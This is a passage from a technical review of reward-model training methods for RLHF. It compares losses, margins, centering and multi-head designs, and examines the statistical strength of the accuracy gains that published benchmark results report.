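for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. However, any two linear heads on bounded features satisfy such an inequality if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. It says something useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small, which requires the two heads to point in nearly the same direction. It also gives a floor and not a ranking. With $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=2$, preference scores of 3 and 2 guarantee attribute averages of at least 1 and 0, but the actual averages could be 1 and 4. Whether the second task improves the preference head is a question for accuracy tests.

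### What the heads cost

The main argument for multiple heads over separate models is that they need fewer parameters. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the network has $M$ parameters, a linear head $L$ and an adapter $A$, then $k$ separate models need $k(M+L)$, $k$ heads on one network need $M+kL$, and $k$ adapters with their own heads need $M+kL+kA$. A low-rank adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the network's weight matrices. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that adapters often have less than 1% of the model's parameters. The table gives the totals for three members, assuming a 7-billion-parameter network with hidden vectors of length 4,096 and adapters that each have 1% of the network's parameters.

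| Ensemble of three | Parameters to store | Passes through the network per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 21 billion | 3 |
| Low-rank adapters | 7.21 billion | 3 |
| Linear heads | 7 billion + 12,288 | 1 |

Adapters save memory but not much computation, because each one changes the hidden vectors and the network has to process the answer again. But they allow ensemble members to differ in what their hidden vectors contain. Zhai and colleagues found that randomly initialised adapters were too alike, so they added a training term that favours linearly independent matrices across adapters. The term applies to only one of the two matrices in each adapter, so it encourages different weights but doesn't guarantee different scores. Adapters may also need to start from a network that has already learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues got poor results without this, so they first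 trained the whole network with several heads on part of the data.

The savings matter most during reinforcement learning, when the reward model must share memory with the policy. Zhang and colleagues could not run reinforcement learning with three separate reward models. Multiple heads can also shorten training. Ahmed and colleagues trained each separate model for three epochs but needed only one epoch for the multi-head model.

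Attribute heads also need little computation. Wang, Xiong and colleagues saved the network's hidden vectors once, fitted the 19 attribute heads on a CPU, and trained the gate on a single GPU. The gate has about 6 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the model, and its input is a hidden vector that the model already computes when scoring the answer. An auxiliary text head adds no computation after training, but the version with the full DPO loss needs a second copy of the language model as a reference during training.

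## Accuracy tests of margins, weights and soft labels

The derivations leave open whether giving some preference pairs extra influence makes a reward model rank new pairs better. Held-out accuracy can answer this, but most of the gains that papers report are around one percentage point, so sampling error matters. When two models rank the same $n$ test pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree can separate them, because exactly one of the two models is right about each of those. If they disagree on a share $q$ of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about

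$$\sqrt{q/n}.$$

With 3,000 test pairs and disagreement on one pair in ten, the standard error is 0.6 points. A difference of less than about twice the standard error could easily be due to chance. The formula accounts only for the choice of test pairs. Retraining with a different random seed also changes accuracy, and most of the comparisons below give a single number for each loss.

### The margins for Llama 2

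Meta ran the best-known test in 2023, on the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. It trained one version without a margin, one with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for its four grades of preference, and one with margins three times as large.

| Accuracy (%) | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
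| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Meta concluded that margins help on clearly different answers, and that larger margins help more on those but hurt on similar answers. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches of annotations. The batches covered both helpfulness and safety, so the helpfulness test set had at most about 14,000 pairs. If two of the models disagreed on one pair in ten, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy was at least 0.27 points. The average gain of 0.5 points from the small margins is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive. The difference of 0.1 points between the small and large margins is too small to distinguish from noise.

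The gain on the clearest pairs is larger but is measured on fewer pairs. Meta doesn't report how many pairs had each grade, but the average accuracies limit how many could have been "significantly better". If more than about a third of the test pairs had been, average accuracy without a margin would have exceeded 62.5%, even if the model had ranked every other pair as badly as the near-ties. So there were at most about 4,600 such pairs, and the standard error was at least 0.47 points, assuming the same rate of disagreement. At that minimum, the gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points are about three standard errors. If only a tenth of the pairs had the top grade, the gains would be 1.5 and 1.9 standard errors. The benefit on clear pairs is therefore probably real, but the further 0.3 points from the larger margins could be chance.

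The evidence that large margins harm accuracy on near-ties is weaker. Accuracy was 0.2 points lower than with no margin, which is less than one standard error even if every test pair had been a near-tie. It was also 0.7 points lower than with the small margins. The small margins raised accuracy on near-ties by 0.5 points, although some loss would make sense under both schemes, because near-ties have a margin of 0 and lose influence relative to the other grades.

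Meta argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. But as Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers, so the share of near-ties in new batches rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. A technique that helps only on clear pairs therefore helps on a smaller share of comparisons as the policy improves. A small gain on clear pairs could still be useful, because missing a bad answer does more damage than choosing wrongly between two good ones.

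The margins also split the test scores into two clusters, a change that accuracy doesn't measure. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, can be sensitive to such changes.

### Margins and weights on the same data

Wang and colleagues tested a weighted loss, which Meta did not. They trained reward models with the plain, soft-margin and weighted losses on the same 6,766 human-labelled pairs, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The margins and weights took the same values, from 1 to 3. They then repeated the comparison from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

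They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 pairs. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat comparisons ("Chat-Hard"), safety, and reasoning about mathematics and code. The overall score is the mean of the four category scores.

| Starting point and loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
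| Language model, soft margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model, weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Rating model, plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Rating model, soft margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Rating model, weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points from the first starting point and by 1.0 from the second. If two of these models rank one pair in twenty differently, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, or slightly more because small categories count as much as large ones. Both gains are therefore more than two standard errors. The soft margin gained 0 and 0.3 points, which is no evidence that it helps.

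There are several reasons to treat even the weighted loss's advantage with some caution. One is that Wang and colleagues also used the benchmark to select their models. For each loss, they searched over three learning rates, evaluated four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the highest overall score, so every number in the table may be the best of twelve. This inflates the scores and makes a small lead less meaningful, though it doesn't obviously favour any one loss, because all were treated the same way.

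Category scores also changed more than the averages suggest. From the first starting point, the soft margin scored 4.1 points higher than the plain loss on safety and 3.1 lower on reasoning. From the second, it scored 0.3 higher on safety and 0.4 higher on reasoning. Much of the change within categories is probably random variation between runs, since a stable effect of margins on safety or reasoning should have produced more similar results in the two experiments.

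A check for contamination also indicates how noisy the scores are. After publishing the model, the researchers learned that 42 of their prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt, often because both used a common template. When they removed these prompts and retrained their best weighted model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Removing so few prompts probably had little effect in itself, so retraining alone may be enough to change the score by a few tenths of a point.

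The quality of the labels may matter as much as the loss. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements for most pairs, averaged the three most similar, and dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three differed by more than two grades. These steps and the exclusion of near-ties raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, from 0.49 to 0.88. Putting the disputed tasks back lowered the weighted model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations for each task lowered it further to 92.3.

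Filtering the labels helped about as much as weighting the loss. The two effects may also depend on each other, since this filtering removes many mistaken labels that would have received large weights. A team with one annotator per pair might not see the same benefit.

### Constant margins and other losses

Liu and colleagues compared losses that do not use human grades. They trained Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter language model, for two epochs on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets, changing only the loss between runs.

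| Loss | RewardBench overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with a penalty on near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
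| Squared distance from a fixed gap | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Separate classification of each answer | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The plain loss came first, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the best overall. The top five losses are within half a point of each other, about one standard error, so it is safer to say that no other loss beat it. The temperature loss directly affects only the scale of the scores, yet its accuracy was 1.5 points lower than the plain loss's on Chat and 0.7 higher on Safety. Differences of that size within a category therefore need no deeper explanation.

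This experiment is sometimes relevant to arguments about Llama 2's margins, but it didn't test them. Its hinge loss used the same margin for every pair, which a reward model can offset by increasing the scale of its scores, and the hinge loss result of 93.3 is reasonably consistent with this. The dataset couldn't show whether margins that follow human grades help, because most of its pairs have no human grade.

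The squared-distance loss, $(d-m)^2$, where $d$ is the score gap and $m$ the target, was one of two clear failures. It scored second lowest overall, although it had the best result on reasoning. It penalises a gap of $m+2$ as much as a gap of $m-2$, so it trains the model to give obvious pairs the same gap as subtle ones.

Separate classification pushes each chosen answer's score above zero and each rejected answer's below zero. This makes sense when chosen answers are good and rejected ones are bad in absolute terms, as with refusals of dangerous requests, and the loss had the highest safety score in the table. But in ordinary chat, the rejected answer may also be good. Training the model to score it below zero stops the model from relying on general signs of quality, which could explain the drop to 74.9%.

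Changes to the training data made a bigger difference than most of the changes to the loss. With the plain loss, the same Gemma model scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 when trained on the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues first assembled, and 93.8 when trained on their filtered set of 80,000. Accuracy rose to 94.3 after they removed prompts that seemed to overlap with the benchmark, although removing real contamination should have lowered it. Another round of filtering left 66,000 pairs and raised accuracy to 96.3. Liu and colleagues did not release that model at the time, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to RewardBench.

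### Margins estimated by a model

Grades from human annotators are expensive, and many public datasets record only which answer won. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first used GPT-4 to add grades to part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, with four categories much like Meta's. Training with the resulting margins raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the graded data and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set.

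Their main method needs no grades. In each training step, it calculates the average score gap $\mu$ over the batch. Pairs with a gap below $\mu$ get a soft margin of $\mu$, and the rest keep the plain loss. Suppose $\mu=1$. A pair with a gap of 0 then gets a push of 0.73 to widen it, up from 0.50, and a pair with a gap of −1 gets 0.88, up from 0.73. At a gap of 1 the push drops abruptly from 0.50 to 0.27. (These figures assume that the training code treats $\mu$ as a constant when it calculates the gradient.)

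Qin and colleagues tested this on five models and six datasets, the broadest comparison discussed here between a margin and the plain loss. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Model | Average gain over six datasets | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 2.1 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
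| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama chat, 7 billion | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, with a median gain of about 0.7 points. Few of these gains would be convincing on their own. The OpenAssistant test set, for example, has only 952 pairs, so the standard error of a difference there is about 1 point if the models disagree on one pair in ten. But chance would rarely produce gains in all 30 comparisons. Either the method helps a little, or something in the procedure consistently favoured it, such as more tuning than the baseline received.

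The largest gain from the margin, on HH with the smallest Pythia model, deserves the least weight. That model reached 58.9% with the plain loss and 65.2% with the margin, while the 1.4-billion-parameter version reached 67.6% with the plain loss. The small model could evidently do much better than 58.9%, and all the models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, so the plain run may have used a poor setting for a model of that size. A search over learning rates for both losses would have shown whether it did.

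A margin can also come from the reward model's own ability to predict text. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed such a margin for models that play fictional or real characters. They keep the language model's original output layer and use it to calculate

$$M=\log\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)-\log\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that this layer assigns to an answer. They call $M$ the act-adaptive margin and subtract it from the score gap. They also add a small loss on text prediction so that the layer stays competent.

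The reasoning is that the label is more trustworthy when the model's output layer gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. If $M$ is 2 and the current gap is 0, the push to widen the gap is 0.88. If $M$ is −2, because the output layer gives the rejected answer a higher probability, the push is only 0.12. A weakness of the formula is that it sums over tokens. Every additional token lowers an answer's total probability, so a long rejected answer tends to make $M$ large whatever its quality.

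Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge consistency with the character's background, using 4,873 expert-labelled pairs, and another to judge how attractive the portrayal was, using 4,600 pairs. The test pairs included characters from the training data and new characters.

| Version | Consistency, familiar characters | Consistency, new characters | Attractiveness, familiar characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
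|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Margin, no text loss | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Margin and text loss | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| Margin, text loss and extra data | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

The headline improvement of 13 points combines all three changes. Going by the first two rows, the margin adds 8.5 points on consistency and 6.4 on attractiveness, averaged over familiar and new characters. The paper calls the first version a Bradley-Terry model but does not make clear whether that version kept the text loss. If it did, the margin adds 12.1 and 11.3 points instead. The text loss added 6 to 9 points on familiar characters but only about 1 on new ones, which is surprising because it was meant to help the model generalise.

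These gains are too large to be explained by sampling error. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 test pairs per cell. Even if the models disagreed on three pairs in ten, the standard error of a difference averaged over two cells would be about 1.7 points.

The bigger concern is that the baseline may have been poorly trained. On new characters, the plain model was barely more accurate than chance. It had trained for two epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times the rate that Liu and colleagues used for a model of similar size. Wang and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch led to overfitting on a dataset not much larger. The margin may have compensated for overly aggressive training, and the plain loss might have closed some of the gap with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs. Compensating for poor settings would still be a benefit,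 since nobody knows the ideal ones in advance, but it would be a much smaller claim than a 13-point advantage over the standard method.

### Soft labels and ordinal ratings

In the idealised derivations, a soft label above 0.5 changes the optimal gap between the two answers' scores but not which answer scores higher. Any gain in accuracy would have to come from handling noise better or using the network's limited capacity better.

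Kim and colleagues, who calculate their soft labels from quality ratings, report that their 7-billion-parameter model had the highest RewardBench score of any model that size as of June 2024. This shows that a model trained on soft labels can be highly accurate, but not how much the labels contributed, because models on a leaderboard also differ in their training data and starting point.

The 1.5-point drop with the squared-distance loss in the comparison by Liu and colleagues is indirect evidence that using the same soft label for every pair could do harm. Like label smoothing, this loss pushes every gap towards one finite value, narrowing any gap that exceeds it. But its pull grows steadily with the excess, while the pull from a label of 0.9 never exceeds 0.1. Label smoothing should therefore do much less harm, if it does any.

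For ordinal ratings, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models. The paper compares its models with many public ones, including a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek, on the RMB benchmark and the preference and correctness parts of the PPE benchmark.

| Model | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
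|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 27 billion parameters | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| Ordinal, 32 billion | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 |
| Ordinal with quality labels, 32 billion | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 68.9 |

The ordinal model has the higher average only because of RMB, where it is almost 18 points ahead. The Bradley-Terry model is 4.4 points better on the preference part of PPE and slightly better on the correctness part. Different teams trained the two models from different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether ordinal ratings beat a single score.

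The last two rows make a more informative comparison because they share a method and base model. Labelling individual answers as good, normal or bad raised the average by 0.3 to 0.4 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by 1.0 point for the 72-billion model. Most of the gain came from the correctness test. Accuracy on RMB fell at the three smaller sizes, and accuracy on RewardBench, which the average excludes, fell at all four, by as much as 2.4 points. The labels therefore did not improve ranking accuracy in general, but they may still be worthwhile because their main purpose is to tie ratings to absolute quality.

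### Which pairs deserve emphasis

Researchers disagree about which pairs a reward model should learn from most, and several report gains from opposite choices. Graded margins and weights emphasise pairs that people found clear. The batch-average margin of Qin and colleagues emphasises pairs that the reward model currently gives similar scores or ranks wrongly. The act-adaptive margin emphasises pairs whose labels agree with the language model's existing probabilities.

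These choices rest on different assumptions about noise. Suppose a pair is mislabelled but the model ranks it correctly, so its gap relative to the label is −2. The plain loss pushes the model towards the mistaken label with a strength of 0.88. With a batch average of 1, Qin and colleagues' margin raises this to 0.95, while an act-adaptive margin of −2 lowers it to 0.50. The strengths are the same if the label is right and the model is wrong, but then the stronger push is more useful. The better choice therefore depends on how often surprising labels are mistakes and how often they contain something the model needs to learn.

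Qin and colleagues argue that margins reduce the effect of ambiguous and incorrect labels. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for their own method, which increases the influence of pairs with below-average gaps, because mislabelled pairs are more likely than others to be in that group. The increase is modest, however, and a pair that the model ranks against its label already has most of its possible influence under the plain loss. The margin mainly affects correctly ranked pairs with small gaps, whose influence it can nearly double. This may be why the method seems to do no harm on noisy datasets.

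Data selection raises the same question more sharply, because an excluded pair has no influence at all. Liu and colleagues first dropped safety pairs that an early reward model already ranked well, reasoning that more training on them would add little. They kept adversarial pairs, in which a harmful request looks innocent or an innocent one looks harmful. Training on all of these reduced general ability more than it improved safety, so they eventually kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model had ranked correctly.

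Fang and colleagues went further in favouring clear pairs when they expanded their training data with unlabelled dialogues. They added the score gap to the act-adaptive margin and accepted pairs with a high total unchanged. For pairs with a low total, they made the rejected answer worse, for example by removing the character's gestures and tone. When they started with 2,250 labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds. When they started with 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four.

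That reversal is roughly as expected when a model selects its own training data. It learns little from pairs it already ranks confidently, and any confident mistakes become training labels. Early on, the added variety may outweigh these problems. The test sets are small, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but there is no sign of continued improvement.

There is better evidence for removing pairs on which annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues' model scored a point lower when they restored such pairs. Disagreement is also more direct evidence of an unreliable label than a small score gap, because two annotators can agree that one answer is only slightly better. A reward model that never trains on these close pairs has little chance of learning the distinctions that matter once the policy's answers are all fairly good. When several judgements per pair are available, it therefore seems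 sensible to filter on disagreement and keep close pairs on which people agree.

The choice is harder when each pair has only one judgement. The act-adaptive margin assumes that surprising labels are wrong, while the batch-average margin assumes that they are mostly right. The published results don't show which assumption is better, because one margin was tested on subjective judgements about role-play and the other on general conversations, web answers and summaries. A fairer test would be to train reward models with each margin on the same data, with a known share of labels deliberately reversed.

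### What accuracy tests miss

Most of these comparisons use a single benchmark, and a lead on one benchmark can disappear on another. The 27-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with their winning loss scored 93.8 on RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that the same model averaged 57.8 on PPE and RMB, the lowest of the nine public models in its comparison. The paper leaves RewardBench out of this average because of known contamination. A half-point difference between losses on RewardBench is therefore a poor guide to which loss would do better on other prompts.

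Some benchmark labels also come from humans and others from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found that their best model was within 2.2 points of Liu and colleagues' model on the parts of Chat-Hard labelled by humans, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4. Liu and colleagues' training data included about 8,500 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, which could explain the gap. A loss that fits GPT-4's judgments more closely would raise a model's score on the GPT-4-labelled parts without making it any better at predicting what people prefer.

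Even a perfect set of test pairs would not test the size or zero point of the scores. Wang and colleagues' best model, which combined the weighted loss with a further adjustment to the network's weights, reached 94.1 on RewardBench. The scores it gave to answers in the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was about equally likely to be chosen or rejected.

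## Accuracy tests of centering and multiple heads

According to the derivations, centering should have little effect on held-out accuracy, because it doesn't change the reward gap within an isolated pair. It could still raise or lower accuracy through the network weights that pairs share. Extra heads can improve accuracy only by changing the shared network, or because they come with labels that a single-head model isn't trained on.

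### A test of the centering penalty

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested centering on reward models that judge answers about images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 preference pairs and varied the weight of the centering penalty from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy generally fell as the weight rose, so they left the penalty out of their default settings and their final model, which they trained on 2.8 million pairs. The paper plots the accuracies without stating them, so it gives no exact figure for the drop in accuracy at 0.01, the weight Hugging Face suggests.

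A comparison of gradients suggests why a large weight might hurt. If $s$ is the sum of a pair's two scores and $\eta$ is the weight, the penalty's gradient with respect to each score has magnitude $2\eta|s|$, while the Bradley-Terry loss's gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The penalty's gradient is therefore guaranteed to be larger when $|s|$ exceeds 5 at a weight of 0.1, or 50 at a weight of 0.01. A large weight could make the network spend much of its early training learning the usual level of scores for each prompt, at the expense of learning which answer is better.

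This is only one experiment on one model. A decline over a range of weights is more convincing than a single low score, but the benchmarks all test the same few trained models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the result gives developers who only need rankings no reason to add the penalty.

### Does centering separate good answers from bad ones?

Di and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the centred loss to score solutions to maths problems, and report 98.89% accuracy on 14,181 pairs. On pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems from MATH-500, a standard test set, its accuracy was 81.37%. The original Qwen3 model, used as a judge without this training, scored 48.45%, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.67%. Di and colleagues say this confirms that the centred loss turns a weak base model into a strong evaluator.

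The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it includes no reward model trained on the same pairs without centering. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs of right and wrong solutions would probably have beaten an untrained judge under either loss. The paper also doesn't report the weight of the penalty or whether the 14,181 pairs were separate from the training data.

Their other evidence is a plot in which the scores of chosen and rejected answers barely overlap. As the derivations showed, centering alone can produce such a plot. Suppose that chosen answers score 2 points higher than rejected ones on average, and that scores also include normally distributed noise for each answer (standard deviation 1) and a normally distributed offset for each prompt (standard deviation 2). The model then ranks 92% of pairs correctly, but a chosen answer to one prompt outscores a rejected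 answer to another only 74% of the time, because the offsets differ between prompts. Shifting each pair so that its scores sum to zero raises the 74% to 98%, while accuracy within pairs stays at 92%.

### A deeper head is different from several heads

Zhang, Yang and colleagues got a much better result by changing the head. Their best version has two layers with a SiLU activation function between them, which makes the head nonlinear. It still produces one score, so it is not an ensemble and does not score separate attributes.

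| Head | VL-RewardBench accuracy (%) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Two layers, no activation | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Two layers, tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| Two layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Three layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Four layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| Five layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The gain of 5.3 points on VL-RewardBench is too large for the choice of test pairs to explain. The benchmark has about 1,250 pairs, so even if the two models disagreed on one in five, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. Training noise is harder to rule out, because accuracy falls with a third layer, falls again with a fourth and rises with a fifth, a pattern that is hard to explain as an effect of depth.

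The result for the head with two layers and no activation is another hint of noise. Multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product, so this head can represent exactly the same scores as a single linear layer. Yet it gained 2.9 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Nearly all the accuracies reported for that benchmark are multiples of 1/170, which suggests it has 170 test pairs, so 2.9 points would be just five pairs.

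The paper also seems to report a second run of its best configuration. In a later comparison of datasets, a model with apparently the same head and training data scored 75.6 on VL-RewardBench and 89.4 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, down from 76.5 and 92.9. An earlier comparison lists a model with the same VL-RewardBench scores, overall and in every category, but describes that type of model as having a linear head. The description may be imprecise, but if it is accurate, a linear head can do almost as well as the best two-layer one.

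*You Only Judge Once* (2026), which presents a reward model that scores several answers in a single pass, later found a much smaller benefit from SiLU. It compared heads on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on 73,000 examples. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% with SiLU and 64.0% with a linear head. The tanh version, which had beaten the linear head by 3.6 points on VL-RewardBench in the earlier study, was 3.5 points worse in this one. A two-layer SiLU head seems worth trying, but a five-point gain is unlikely.

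### Training preference and attribute heads together

The most detailed accuracy tests of attribute heads come from *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Its joint model puts equal weight on the Bradley-Terry loss for the preference head and the squared-error loss for the attribute heads. The preference pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets.

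The paper gives a bound to connect the two losses. Let $P$ be the model's predicted preference for a pair, $P^*$ the true preference, and MSE the mean squared error of the scores of individual answers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|P-P^*|\;\le\;\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

The factor of ¼ comes from the slope of the sigmoid, which never exceeds ¼, so an error of 1 in the score gap changes the predicted preference by at most 25 percentage points. The factor of 2 depends on an assumption that the paper doesn't state. If the errors on the two answers are $e_A$ and $e_B$, the mean squared error of the gap is $2\,\mathrm{MSE}-2\,\mathbb{E}[e_Ae_B]$, so the bound holds if the two errors tend to have the same sign or are unrelated. If they tend to have opposite signs, the factor may have to be 4 instead of 2.

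In practice the bound is loose. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 5 percentage points would require an MSE of 0.02. If a prompt-specific offset made both scores too high by 10, every gap between scores could still be correct, but the bound would be 3.5, which is uninformative because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound also applies to any reward model, whatever heads it has.

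A separate theorem supports joint training using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Ratings add to the information in the pairs, so the estimated parameters vary less from one training set to another, and the scores of both heads should become more accurate. The argument assumes that one set of network weights is right for both tasks, so that learning to rate attributes never biases the preference head. In this argument, all of the added information comes from the ratings, so a second head trained on copies of the same preference labels would add none.

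### How much the joint model gains

The experiments used two base models, Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and training sets of two sizes. The smaller set had 40,000 preference pairs, plus 20,000 answers from HelpSteer2 that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The larger set had 400,000 pairs, plus 240,000 answers rated by a GPT model. The single-head models were trained only on the pairs. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, using only the preference head's score for the joint model.

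| Training method | Gemma, 40,000 pairs | Gemma, 400,000 pairs | Mistral, 40,000 pairs | Mistral, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, one head | 64.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 76.3 |
| Soft margin | 66.1 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
| Label smoothing | 61.1 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Ensemble of three separate models | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| Linear reward head with text head | 69.5 | 71.5 | 76.2 | 79.5 |
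| Two-layer reward head with text head | 66.8 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Joint preference and attribute heads | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.8 | 79.8 |

The joint model beats the plain single-head model by 3.5 to 9.3 points and scores highest in every column. It also does better on test pairs from the same source as its training pairs, where the Gemma version gains about four points with either amount of data.

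However, the authors took the baseline scores on RewardBench from the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues. Any difference in how the two teams trained their models is therefore part of the measured gain. The table also shows how much these scores move for reasons that have little to do with the technique. The margin gained about 2 points on both Gemma runs and lost 5.7 and 1.8 on the Mistral runs, and label smoothing ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 3.6. (The paper's formula for label smoothing has a mistake that reduces it to the plain loss multiplied by 0.8. If the training code had the same mistake, those differences would be almost pure noise.)

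The paper does include some baselines trained for the study, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Joint training raised the preference head's accuracy from 52.9% to 56.4% with one dataset and from 65.8% to 69.6% with another. These gains are similar to the smaller ones in the table, though the 52.9% baseline is barely better than guessing.

The attribute heads gained more than the preference head did. With Mistral and the smaller dataset, attribute heads trained on ratings alone, with their scores averaged, reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 79.9% in the joint model. This comparison does not separate the effect of adding a preference head from the effect of adding preference labels, because the joint model had 40,000 preference pairs that the attribute-only model lacked.

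Part of the improvement seems to come from less noise in the attributes that describe style, complexity and verbosity. An average over five attributes will rank answers badly if two of them are mostly noise. On benchmark pairs where both answers are written in the same style, the two answers should get nearly equal scores for these attributes. The variance of the difference in complexity scores fell from 1.29 with attribute heads alone to 0.11 in the jointly trained model, while the variance for helpfulness fell only from 0.83 to 0.62.

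How the attributes are combined matters at least as much. With the same Mistral model and datasets, training a gate to choose the attribute weights for each prompt raised accuracy from 79.9% to 89.0%. The abstract's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms one with 70 billion is based on this version, which beat the larger model's 88.8% by 0.2 points. On fewer than 3,000 pairs, that lead is a tie, although matching a model ten times the size is still impressive.

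### Predicting text as the second task

The text head in the table is the auxiliary head of Yang and colleagues. It is a cleaner test of adding a head than the attribute ratings, because the text comes from the same preference pairs and needs no further labelling. With a linear reward head, the model with the text head scored 3.2 to 7.7 points higher than the plain model and only 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than the joint model.

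The two versions with a text head provide another test of head depth. Replacing the linear reward head with a two-layer one lowered accuracy in all four columns, by 0.3 to 2.7 points. The two-layer head used an activation function other than SiLU, but the result adds to the doubts about whether deeper heads generally help.

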